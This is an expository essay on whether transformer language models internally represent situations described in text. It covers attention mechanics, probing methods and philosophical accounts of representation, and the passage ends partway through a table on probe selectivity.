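# Whether transformer language models can represent situations they never directly observe

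## What it means to represent a situation one has not observed

Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. Nearly everything they write about, from chess openings to heart surgery, comes to them through written text. Researchers disagree about whether the models form internal representations of the things that text describes. Some think a model only learns very good statistics on which words go together. Others think it also represents the situation a text describes and uses that representation to predict what comes next.

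Suppose a text says that a room contains a chest, that the only thing in the chest is an old key, and then, "You pick up the key." The chest is now empty, though the text never states this. Whoever continues the story needs to know it, because the player may use the key or wander off but cannot take an apple out of the chest. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) opens with this example, then looks for traces of such facts inside two language models.

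### What a language model stores and what it computes

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. In training, a program feeds it a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program then adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Current models train this way on trillions of tokens of text, without labels stating facts about the situations it describes.

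There is reason to expect this training to produce more than word statistics. In the lecture *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) described how a story comes about. The world starts in some state and passes into others under the rules of physics and social life, and a writer describes some of this. The most reliable way to predict the text would be to infer the state, run it forward and describe the result. But a model can predict a good deal of text without being reliable. Andreas gives the example of a story in which two girls shop for a present and one warns the other not to buy Jack a top, because he already has one. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, continued the story by having Jack get a top and the other girl promise to buy it. Newer models no longer make this mistake, but neither result is enough to establish what happens inside the models.

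A transformer language model can hold information in its weights or in its hidden states. The weights are fixed once training ends and are the same for every text the model reads. The hidden states are lists of numbers that the model computes anew for each text, one for each token at each layer. The weights can store the fact that keys open locks, but not the fact that a particular key is in a particular chest, because the chest did not exist until the text introduced it. For this reason, Li and colleagues set stored background knowledge aside and asked only about "novel situations described by novel text".

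### Situations and information states

A situation, loosely, is a set of entities with their properties and relations at a given time, real or imagined. Linguists have no agreed definition beyond that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Situations in Natural Language Semantics*, the theories that gave the word its technical use treat situations as parts of a world that leave much of the rest open. Li and colleagues use a complete version, which makes situations easier to count. They fix a list of entities, properties and relations, and a situation then makes every proposition formed from that list either true or false.

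An information state represents what a text leaves open. It is the set of all situations compatible with the text so far. A proposition is true in an information state if it holds in every situation in the set, false if it holds in none, and unknown if it holds in some but not others.

The key may or may not be in the chest, the apple may or may not be in the chest, and someone may or may not have eaten the apple. These three propositions are independent, so they allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations. The columns on the right show which situations remain possible as the text goes on.

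| Key in chest | Apple in chest | Apple eaten | Before any text | "The only thing in the chest is an old key" | "You pick up the key" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | yes | possible | – | – |
| yes | yes | no | possible | – | – |
| yes | no | yes | possible | possible | – |
| yes | no | no | possible | possible | – |
| no | yes | yes | possible | – | – |
| no | yes | no | possible | – | – |
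| no | no | yes | possible | – | possible |
| no | no | no | possible | – | possible |

The sentence about the old key is consistent with two possible situations. The apple is not in the chest in either of them, although the sentence doesn't mention an apple, and someone has eaten the apple in only one.

Picking up the key also leaves two possible situations, but the text had ruled out both of them one sentence earlier, so this update cannot work by elimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Semantics*, on the branch of linguistics that treats meanings as instructions for updating information, gives an example of each kind of update. An announcement such as "not P" removes possibilities and never restores any. A command in a programming language overwrites a stored value, and the old value may be lost for good. A reader who only added facts to a list would record the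 key as both in the chest and in somebody's hand.

One complication for experiments is that background knowledge links the propositions, even though they are formally independent. Most readers know that an eaten apple is no longer in any chest, which rules out two of the eight situations before they read the text. A model has to get that knowledge from its weights, so even a toy example involves both stored knowledge and computation from the text.

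The other problem is the number of situations. Twenty yes/no propositions already allow more than a million, and no practical system could list them all. Li and colleagues instead describe an information state by labeling each proposition as true, false or unknown. This shortcut is sensible, but it loses information about how propositions depend on each other. Suppose the reader learns that either the key or the apple is in the chest, but not both. Four situations remain, yet all three propositions are still labeled unknown. A test of the labels alone would miss what the reader has learned. This hardly matters for the simple texts in their study, and they say that they rely on the simplest parts of the formal theory.

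### Situation models in psychology

Psychologists came to a similar idea by studying human readers. Until the early 1980s, many of them thought that understanding a text meant building a mental representation of the text itself (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998, *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*). Two books published in 1983 changed that view by proposing that readers also build a representation of what the text describes. Philip Johnson-Laird called this a "mental model", and Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch called it a "situation model".

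Graesser and Zwaan describe three resulting levels of representation. The surface code preserves the exact wording, the textbase preserves the propositions but not the wording, and the situation model represents the people, things and events themselves. *Propositional density* gives the example of "The boy helped the girl" and "The girl was helped by the boy", which differ in surface code but share a textbase. A situation model is also more specific than general knowledge. Zwaan and Radvansky contrast general knowledge of restaurant visits with the model of one particular lunch at Chez Pierre in October 1997, which a person builds partly from that knowledge. The distinction is similar to the one between a language model's weights, which hold general knowledge, and its hidden states, which are computed for a particular text.

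The classic evidence is a 1972 experiment by Bransford, Barclay and Franks. People heard that three turtles rested on a floating log and that a fish swam beneath them. Later they often believed they had heard that the fish swam beneath *it*, the log. Other people heard the same sentence with the turtles resting *beside* the log, and they rarely made that error. The error changes the same pronoun in both cases, but if the turtles are on the log, a fish beneath them is also beneath the log, whereas if they are beside it, the fish need not be. People seemed to have remembered the layout of the scene but not the pronoun.

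This well-known result has not replicated consistently. In *Three turtles in danger*, Jahn (2004) reproduced it only when the text signalled that the spatial relation mattered causally. According to the *Sentence memory* entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, a 2025 Bulgarian attempt by Rachev found no significant effect of this kind, though the atlas classes the outcome as uninformative. Readers probably build situation models but may leave out details that seem not to matter.

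Zwaan and Radvansky describe a study in which Gernsbacher, Varner and Faust gave college students written, spoken and picture stories. Scores on written and spoken stories correlated at .92, on written and picture stories at .82, and on picture and spoken stories at .72. Zwaan and Radvansky attribute these correlations to a general skill at building situation models, whatever the medium, though differences in general ability or effort could also produce them. Researchers still use the distinction between levels. Demaree, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Video, text, and memory*, tested people's memory of short texts separately for verbatim wording, paraphrase and inference.

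A correct answer about a story is weaker evidence of a situation model in a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, than in a person. Graesser and Zwaan note that people usually keep the exact wording of only the latest clause, so whatever they remember of a story ten minutes later must exist in some other form. A transformer, however, can go back to every token in its prompt. If it answers correctly that the chest is empty, it may have kept track of the chest all along, or it may have gone back to the wording when the question came. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) borrows the psychologists' term and tests for situation models through a model's outputs, using 192 passages in which a character moves an item. A model that has followed events should give a higher probability to the place where the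 item ended up than to the place where it started. Such a test can show that a model lost track, but researchers have to look at the hidden states to find out in what form it keeps track.

### Four ways of not observing

A system observes a situation directly when the situation acts on its sensors without anyone first putting it into words. A camera pointed at a chest observes the chest directly, while a reader of the sentence "the chest is empty" relies on testimony. A text-only model, which learns from text and receives no other input, therefore directly observes only text. It can observe which word follows "old" in a prompt, but not the thing that word refers to.

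One borderline case is a model that runs a program and reads the error message. The model receives text, but no person described anything. The message depends on what the computer just did, much as a gauge's reading depends on the pressure in a pipe, so it seems fair to count this as observation through an instrument.

A situation can escape direct observation in at least four ways.

- The prompt describes it. The key in the chest is of this kind: the model has the words and has to get from them to the room.
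- It lies behind the training data but never appears there. A model that learns from written records of chess games reads lists of moves. Every list came from pieces on a board, and the board itself is in none of them.
- No text states it, so the model has to infer it. *Propositional density* gives the example of reading that a firecracker exploded and concluding that someone lit the fuse. The emptiness of the chest belongs here too, although the rest of the room does not.
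- It involves a sense that the system lacks. A text-only model can read any number of sentences in which tomatoes are red, and no light has ever reached it.

These can overlap, but they raise different difficulties. Researchers know the true state of the chest or the chessboard and can compare it with what they find in the model. For colour, it is unclear what they should compare. *Is color continuously activated in mental simulations across a broader discourse context?* describes how psychologists first took situation models to be amodal, meaning that the format belongs to no particular sense. Many now think that situation models are perceptual, so that reading about a red tomato partly re-enacts seeing one. If that is right, a text-only model might match the structure of a reader's situation model but lack its perceptual part.

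The leading models of 2026 take in images, search the web, run programs and operate other software, so they observe a good deal that earlier models only read about. A text-only model is still the clean test case, because if it places orange between red and yellow, it must have learned that from text. A model trained on millions of photographs may have learned it from the photographs instead. Even a model with a camera depends on description for most of what it deals with, such as last week's meeting or the plot of a novel.

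### Representing, referring and understanding

Participants in this debate tend to conflate three questions: whether a model represents a situation, whether its words refer to things in the world, and whether it understands what it reads. Answering one does not settle the others.

Representing something is different from referring to it. A reader can represent the chest in detail, with its key and later without it, even though the word "chest" refers to no actual chest because the story is made up. A photocopy of a letter about Shakespeare contains a name that refers to Shakespeare, but the photocopier represents nothing about him. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) makes a related distinction, allowing that written words can refer and have meaning without assuming that the language model that produced them can itself refer. It also distinguishes reference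 from meaning. In its usage only nouns refer, so "was born" does not refer, though it is typically meaningful.

Understanding is harder to separate from representation, because some researchers define one in terms of the other. Zwaan and Radvansky report that many in their field equate comprehension with building a coherent situation model. Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025), in *What does it mean to understand language?*, also hold that understanding requires rich mental models of what a text describes. They add that the brain's language system is too limited to build such models and has to pass information to regions that deal with minds, objects, places and perception. A language model that tracks the chest well has understood the story by the first standard, but whether it meets the second depends largely on how rich its representation is and whether any part of the network performs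 the functions of those other brain regions.

According to the book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed in 2022 agreed that a model that learns from text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The book also cites Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer's suggestion that the question may have no single answer, because there may be different kinds of understanding. Whether a model represents the empty chest is a narrower question that experiments can test. Li and colleagues presented their study as empirical evidence against the argument that a system without access to the world outside language cannot represent meaning at all, and they claimed success only "in this narrow sense".

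## How attention gives words a representation of their context

To represent the fact that the chest is empty, a language model has to combine information from several words. It starts with one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. These starting vectors depend only on the token, so "bank" gets the same one in a fishing story as in a robbery story. Each layer then changes the vectors using information from the surrounding text. The result is a contextual representation, a hidden state that depends on both the word and its context.

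### From one vector per word to one per occurrence

Older word vectors, such as word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014), were learned from which words tend to occur near each other, and each word got a single vector for all its senses. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) describes such a vector as roughly an average of the senses, weighted by how common they are. If three quarters of the uses of "bank" are financial and one quarter are about rivers, the vector is about 0.75 × (money sense) + 0.25 × (river sense). This average summarises how people use the word in general, but it doesn't show which sense a particular sentence uses.

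Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) introduced a popular alternative called ELMo in *Deep contextualized word representations*. They trained one network to predict the next word and another to predict the previous word, then built word vectors from the internal states of both, so the vector for "bank" depended on the whole sentence. Adding ELMo to existing systems improved the best results on six language tasks. For example, it raised one system's score on a reading-comprehension test from 81.1 to 85.8.

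ELMo used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and have to carry information from one word to another through all the words in between. The transformer connects any two tokens directly. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. Google's BERT (2018) and OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) then used it to produce contextual representations. BERT fills in missing words using the text on both sides. GPT-2 predicts the next token from the text before it, as most current language models do.

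### Attention, worked by hand

In each layer, the model multiplies every token's hidden state by three learned matrices. This gives each token a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. Queries and keys determine how much information one token takes from another, and the values are the information it takes. The formula is:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, with one token per row. QKᵀ scores every query against every key by taking their dot product, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The model divides these scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. Softmax then turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. For each token, the model multiplies the values by these weights and adds them up.

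In this example, the sentence is "Rivers have banks" and each word is one token. The keys have four entries, so √d = 2, and the query for "banks" has dot products of 4, 0 and 0 with the three keys. The scaled scores are 2, 0 and 0. Since *e*² is about 7.39 and *e*⁰ is 1, the exponentials add up to about 9.39, and the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. In the table, the first entry of each value vector stands for water and the second for money. Value vectors in a real model have many more entries, without such labels.

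| Token | Scaled score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rivers | 2 | 0.79 | (4, 0) | (3.16, 0) |
| have | 0 | 0.11 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| banks | 0 | 0.11 | (2, 2) | (0.22, 0.22) |
| Sum | | | | (3.38, 0.22) |

The result is mostly the value of "Rivers". If the sentence were "Savers need banks", with a value of (0, 4) for "Savers" and everything else the same, the sum would be (0.22, 3.38).

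Dividing by √d keeps the weights from becoming too extreme. With unscaled scores of 4, 0 and 0, "Rivers" would get a weight of 0.96. The problem grows with the number of entries in the vectors. Vaswani and colleagues used keys with 64 entries. If the entries of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance 64 and so a typical size of about 8. Scores that large would often put nearly all the weight on one token, which makes the weights hard to adjust in training. Dividing by √64 = 8 brings the typical size back to 1.

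A weighted sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so attention alone does not capture word order. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a position-dependent vector to each token's starting vector. Without position information, a model like BERT would compute the same hidden state for "tiger" in "the tiger punched the panther" and "the panther punched the tiger".

### Heads, feed-forward layers and the residual stream

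One attention head performs the calculation above. Vaswani and colleagues put eight heads in each layer, each with its own matrices, because a single head has to average everything with one set of weights. With several heads, one can connect "banks" to "Rivers" while another connects a verb to its subject. Researchers have since found heads with specific functions, including some that help tie a property to the right entity. The model joins the outputs of all the heads and uses another matrix to convert the result to the length of the hidden state.

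A feed-forward network then processes each token separately, so no information moves between tokens here. In the original transformer, it expands a hidden state from 512 entries to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the result back to 512.

Neither step replaces the hidden state. The model adds their outputs to what was there before:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

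Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. If "banks" starts at (2, 2) and the rest of the layer adds nothing, it moves to about (5.4, 2.2) after "Rivers" and to (2.2, 5.4) after "Savers". The starting vector is still part of the sum, and later layers can add to it or cancel some of it. (The original transformer also rescaled the sum after each addition. Most later models rescale only the copy that the next step reads.)

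The same thing happens in real models. *ICA Lens* (2026) followed the word "bank" through GPT-2 Small in a text that uses it twice for a financial institution and twice for the edge of a river. All four vectors are identical at the start and separate in later layers. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) used this difference between starting vectors and later ones. It trained a program to predict, from readers' brain activity, either a language model's starting vectors or its hidden states at layer 20 of 32. The program could benefit from tracking the story only when it predicted the layer-20 states, because a starting vector contains nothing about the story.

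In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) found that this separation was largest in the middle layers. They compared pairs of sentences that share an ambiguous word, in models with 12, 28 and 64 layers. The word's two hidden states became more alike again towards the end, while the next-token predictions differed most in the final layers.

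### The causal mask and the fixed number of layers

In models like GPT-2, a token can take information only from itself and earlier tokens. A causal mask enforces this by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity, so softmax gives those tokens a weight of zero. Without the mask, a model in training could copy the next token instead of predicting it. BERT has no causal mask, so its tokens can also take information from later ones.

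As a result, information about an entity may be stored at a later token than its name. In "The tiger punched the panther", the hidden state on "tiger" would be the same if the tiger had fallen asleep. The punch can affect only the hidden state on "punched" and those after it. Likewise, when the player picks up the key, the hidden states on the earlier word "chest" stay the same, so the model has to record the change at a later token or compute it when a prediction depends on it.

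When a model attends only to earlier words, a clue that comes after a word cannot affect that word's hidden states. This is easy to overlook when designing an experiment. Scott and colleagues, for example, pair "I went to the bank for money" with "I went to the bank for fishing". The sentences are identical up to "bank", so the hidden states on that word are identical in every layer. In another of their examples, "The bank of the river was muddy", only "The" comes before "bank". The hidden state on "bank" can differ from its hidden state in some other sentence, but not because of the river. Pairs like "The dark cloud" and "The data cloud" avoid the problem by putting the clue first. Scott and colleagues' control for word order does not correct for clues that come too late, so their result for the middle layers may partly reflect other differences in the preceding words.

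A second consequence is that the model must do all its computation for each token in a fixed number of layers. Each layer reads only the output of the layer below. If the model needs 20 layers to work out what "bank" means, the tenth layer at a later token cannot use the result.

In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) argued that this causes some of the mistakes language models make. In one of their prompts for Google's Gemma 2, somebody with a fishing rod sees a bank, and the model has to answer whether the bank is a geographical feature. Accuracy fell sharply when they added unrelated sentences to the prompt. The words of the question took most of their information from "bank" in the middle layers. With the added sentences, the right sense of "bank" tended to emerge later, sometimes too late for the question to use it.

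To test whether a model can work out a word's meaning in too late a layer to use it, researchers copied the hidden state of "bank" from a later layer into an earlier one, and accuracy rose. It rose by a similar amount when they prevented the copied state from getting any extra processing, so the gain seems to have come from making the state available earlier. They tried many combinations of layers for each question and counted a success if any of them worked, which inflates the gain, but random changes with a similar search helped far less. A model can also get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps, because every token it writes goes back in at the bottom layer.

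### Does context sensitivity show that a model represents the situation?

A transformer gives "bank" different hidden states in different sentences because attention mixes in values from other tokens. This happens even with random weights, before any training. The difference alone is therefore not evidence that the model represents a riverside in one sentence and a building in another, or that it has learned anything about situations.

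Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's vectors vary between sentences in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The words "the", "of" and "to" were among those that varied most. These words don't have distinct senses the way "bank" does, and they don't name anything in the situation being described. Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of contexts a word appears in, rather than its number of senses, drives the variation.

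A harder test compares sentences that describe different situations in nearly the same words. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "Renzo Furlan won 6–3, 6–4 against Thomas Johansson in the finals" and the same sentence with the names swapped. A measure that counts shared words rates the two as similar, even though the winners differ. If a model represents the match, its hidden states should reflect who won, not just which name came first.

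In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 and Persimmon. They compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with its passive form, "The author was saved by the lawyer", and with the reversed event, "The author saved the lawyer". In all four models, the hidden state for the original sentence was closer to the one for the reversed event than to the one for the passive. People who rated the same kinds of pairs found the original and the passive more similar.

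These similarities mostly reflect the dominant features of a hidden state and can hide weaker ones. Denning and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to detect whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver. They used 1,200 sentences in 12 grammatical forms, such as "It was the milk that the man gave to the woman". The classifiers that used hidden states were mostly less than 60% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. One that used the weights of a single attention head in BERT reached 79%. BERT evidently represented who did what, but this had little effect on the hidden states they examined. I would not conclude much about current models from this, because the largest of the four models had only 8 billion parameters and the classifiers could detect only simple linear patterns.

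Newer systems also have trouble with such pairs. Embedding models, which compress a whole text into one vector, are common in search engines. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these models placed the vector for a translated sentence closer to the English original or to an altered version. No model got every case right, and the models had more trouble detecting a swap in who did what to whom than an added "not". They also did worse on longer texts, even though only one sentence in each had changed.

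Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found that one embedding model gave a similarity of 0.96 to an instruction to "withhold" a study drug and an instruction to "administer" it. But this comparison is somewhat misleading, because reversing an instruction usually changes one word, while paraphrasing it changes most of them. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the best models distinguished them fairly well. The study had only ten pairs per condition, but it fits with Scott and colleagues' finding that two vectors in the late layers can be very similar and still differ in a way that changes the prediction. High similarity is therefore weak evidence that a model fails to represent a difference between two situations.

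### Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights seem to be more direct evidence, since they show which tokens a model draws on. Vaswani and colleagues hoped that these weights would make models easier to interpret, and noted that many attention heads seemed to follow the structure of sentences.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, challenged the use of attention weights to explain a network's output. One of their networks classified a film review as negative, with most of its attention on the word "waste". They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but left the output unchanged. The new weights emphasised "was" instead, and the network gave the same probability that the review was negative. If both sets of weights lead to the same answer, it is hard to argue that the first set explains it. Across their tests, the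 networks' original weights also agreed only weakly with other measures of how much each word mattered.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that whether attention explains a model's output depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights but left the rest of the network as it was. Wiegreffe and Pinter transferred the learned weights to a simpler network, which then did much better than when it learned by itself, according to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022). The alternative weights did poorly on this test, so the original ones had captured something useful about the words. On some datasets, though, giving every word the same weight worked about as well as using learned weights, which suggests that those tasks hardly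 needed attention.

Both papers studied recurrent networks with attention added. The worked example shows why the weights are harder to interpret in a transformer. A weight determines how much of a value the model adds, but not what the value contains. The value of "have" was (0, 0), so it would contribute nothing even with a weight of 0.9. And if two tokens have the same value, moving weight from one to the other doesn't change the result. This may happen in an example from *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023): "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden". A model asked where Sandra is can get "garden" from either sentence, though only the second is about Sandra.

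In higher layers, a token's hidden state also contains information from other tokens, so a large attention weight on "banks" may mostly bring in information about rivers. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, conclude that attention patterns are "thoroughly insufficient" for strong claims about how information flows through a network, and that researchers have to change something inside the model and observe the effect. When Lepori and colleagues set the attention to the fishing rod clue to zero in the early layers, accuracy fell, but the same change made almost no difference from about halfway up the network.

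## When an internal state counts as a representation

Machine learning researchers often call any hidden state a representation. In that sense, a model represents the chest as soon as it reads the word "chest", even if its weights are random. Philosophers of cognitive science usually use the term more narrowly, for an internal stand-in that a system uses to deal with something else. Most agree that such a state must carry information about the thing and that the system must use this information. They disagree about whether the state must be capable of being wrong, whether its structure must mirror the thing's structure, and whether it needs a history of selection or learning.

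Two philosophers have adapted these ideas to language models. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria (information, use and misrepresentation) and describes an experimental test for each. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, requires a state to carry information the system can exploit and to help cause robust behaviour related to what it represents. Harding presents the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not a strict definition. Yetman considers the conditions jointly sufficient but leaves open whether all are necessary.

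### Information and use

Both accounts measure information as mutual information:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose the chest is empty in half of a collection of stories, so the uncertainty about whether it is empty is 1 bit. If one entry of the hidden state is positive whenever the chest is empty and negative otherwise, knowing that entry leaves no uncertainty, so it carries 1 bit about the chest. If its sign is right in only 90% of the stories where the chest is empty and 90% of those where it isn't, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the entry carries about 0.53 bits.

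Carrying information about something is a weak condition for representing it. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as Wu notes in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), but the tree does nothing with the ring count. Mutual information is also symmetric, so a tree's age carries as much information about its rings as the rings carry about its age, yet nobody thinks the age represents the rings.

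For Yetman, a state represents something only if it influences the system's behaviour in a way that fits what the state is supposed to be about. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A driver uses only the information about the streets, and someone who soaks up spilled milk with the map uses none of its information. Yetman also requires the behaviour to persist through small changes in conditions. A simple thermostat arguably meets this standard, because its metal strip bends as the room warms and the bending switches off the heating.

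### The possibility of error

According to the 2024 paper *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. Smoke, for example, carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. A representation, however, can be wrong, as it would be if a model still had a state that stood for a key in the chest after the player had taken the key. This error is different from having no state about the chest at all.

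Harding requires that a representation can be wrong because errors help explain failures. Suppose BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb, which makes sense only if a hidden state can be wrong about a part of speech. Wu's conditions are stricter because the error must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just to an observer.

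Yetman leaves out the condition that a representation must be capable of error. A driver with an accurate map who always lines up its compass rose backwards will keep getting lost. A driver whose map is wrong about everything but the highways will do fine by staying on them. An accurate representation can thus lead to failure and an inaccurate one to success. This is a good argument against defining representation by success, but it is weaker against Harding's criterion, which only requires that error be possible, because both maps could be wrong about a street.

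### Structure that the system exploits

The distances and turns between the marks on a map mirror those between the streets, so a driver can plan a route that nobody has driven before. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) treats such structural correspondence as a source of representational content in its own right, alongside correlation. One of the book's main examples is the cognitive map in the rat hippocampus. Particular cells there fire when the rat is at particular places, which is a correlation. Shea also claims that relations between the cells mirror relations between the places, and that the rat uses those relations to find its way.

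It is easy to make one set of things mirror the structure of another. Anyone can pair the coins in a jar with the intersections of Toronto and call two coins "neighbours" if a street connects their intersections. The coins then have the same structure as the city, but they are useless to a driver who doesn't already know the city. The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's theory of perception. Shea therefore requires that the system also exploit the correspondence. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examine whether a transformer trained on taxi routes has a matching structure and exploits it.

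Accidental matches can also make AI models seem more alike than they are. Some researchers have reported that larger models arrange the same inputs in more similar ways, and have suggested that the models are converging on the structure of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a follow-up study in which Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance matches and found that many of these similarities disappeared. Landau and Keren add that even a genuine similarity between two models would not show what their internal states are about.

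### A history of selection or learning

Suppose someone puts a hot lamp next to the thermostat. The strip bends, the heating goes off and the room gets cold. The strip may have misrepresented the temperature of the room, or it may have correctly represented the temperature next to the lamp. Its position correlates with both temperatures, so correlation cannot determine which one it represents.

If dogs usually cause a certain brain state, but a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too, the state might represent dogs and occasionally be wrong, or it might represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and never be wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

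Teleosemantics tries to solve this problem by tying content to function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, proponents usually take a thing's function to be whatever natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. If a brain state helped an animal's ancestors because it indicated dogs, then it represents dogs, and it is in error when a horse triggers it. A device's function can come from its designer's purpose instead. The 2025 paper *Is there a future for AI without representation?* observes that a rock can carry information just as a thermometer does, and that a natural reply is that only the thermometer has the function of representing temperature.

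The best-known objection comes from Donald Davidson, who imagined in 1987 that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact duplicate of a person. "Swampman" would behave just like the original, but neither evolution nor learning has shaped its brain, so on classical versions of teleosemantics its internal states represent nothing. As Landau and Keren explain, Shea accepts that a new Swampman has no settled representational content, but thinks it can acquire some as it interacts with its surroundings and learns from feedback.

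Shea's answer is important for language models because they learned, although they did not evolve. Training strengthens internal states that improve prediction, so it can plausibly give them functions. But Harding points out that companies train a model in several stages with different objectives, and users then give it tasks nobody optimised it for. Moreover, the first objective is to predict text, so a hidden state might have the function of tracking the chest, or just of tracking which words tend to follow a passage about a chest. Harding avoids this question by defining representation relative to a task the researcher chooses. Whether a state with the right function also refers to something in the world is a further question.

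The table applies all five conditions to the examples. For the map, the system is the driver together with the map.

| Case | Carries information | System uses it | Can be wrong | Exploited structure | History |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree rings | yes | no | no | no | no relevant function |
| Thermostat | yes | yes | only given a function | hardly any | design |
| Misread map | yes | yes, badly | yes | yes | design |
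| New Swampman | yes, once it looks around | yes | disputed | yes | none |

The thermostat scores low on structure because its switch responds only to whether the strip has passed one point. Tree rings would do better if the system included a forester who counts them to estimate the tree's age. A drought can cause an extra ring, which would make the forester's estimate wrong even though nothing has gone wrong in the tree.

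Experiments on a finished model cannot establish how it got its weights. If randomly generated weights happened to match a trained model's exactly, every probe and edit would give the same result on both models. Evidence about a model's history therefore has to come from records of its training.

### What a probe can show

To build a probe, researchers run a model on texts for which they know the right answer, such as whether the chest is empty. They save the hidden states, train a small classifier to predict the answer from them, and test it on new texts. The model itself does not change. A linear probe has the form:

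p(y | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the hidden state, and p(y | h) is the probability the probe assigns to answer y. The matrix W has one row of weights for each answer, and b adds a constant to each answer's score. Suppose h is (1, 0), b is zero, and the rows of W are (2, 0) for "key in chest" and (0, 2) for "chest empty". The scores are 2 and 0, and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

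A successful probe shows that the hidden states carry information about the property, and Harding explains how to put a lower bound on the amount. The probe's average loss measures how surprising the right answers are, given its predictions. In expectation, this loss cannot be lower than the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state h is known. For a property Z, it follows that:

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − loss

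If a probe predicts a property with two equally likely answers at an average loss of 0.3 bits, the hidden states carry at least 0.7 bits about that property. If the probe fails, the loss is high and we can learn almost nothing from the bound. The hidden states may lack the information, or they may hold it in a form the probe cannot use.

A probe does not show whether the model uses the information, or which of several correlated properties the hidden state tracks. Yetman describes an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on the hidden states of Meta's LLaMA to tell true statements from false ones. The probes did well until the researchers added negations to the statements. Accuracy then fell sharply, in some cases below chance, so the probes had probably learned something that was only correlated with truth in the original statements. Yetman replies that such a probe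 still finds information about truth, if only indirectly. That satisfies the information condition, but it does not justify calling the state a representation of truth.

### A strong enough probe can find almost anything

A model's hidden states usually preserve nearly everything in the text. For this reason, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, warn that a powerful enough probe with enough training data could learn any task from them. In the extreme case, a probe could reconstruct the story from the hidden states and then infer that the chest is empty, so it would be accurate even if the model had not made that inference.

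One response is to use simple probes, because if a linear probe can extract some information, the much larger model probably can too. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt, where an adult can surely follow any clues that a child can.

Hewitt and Liang's response is to measure how much a probe can learn without help from the property in question. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo's hidden states. For a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45, and the word kept this label wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

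selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

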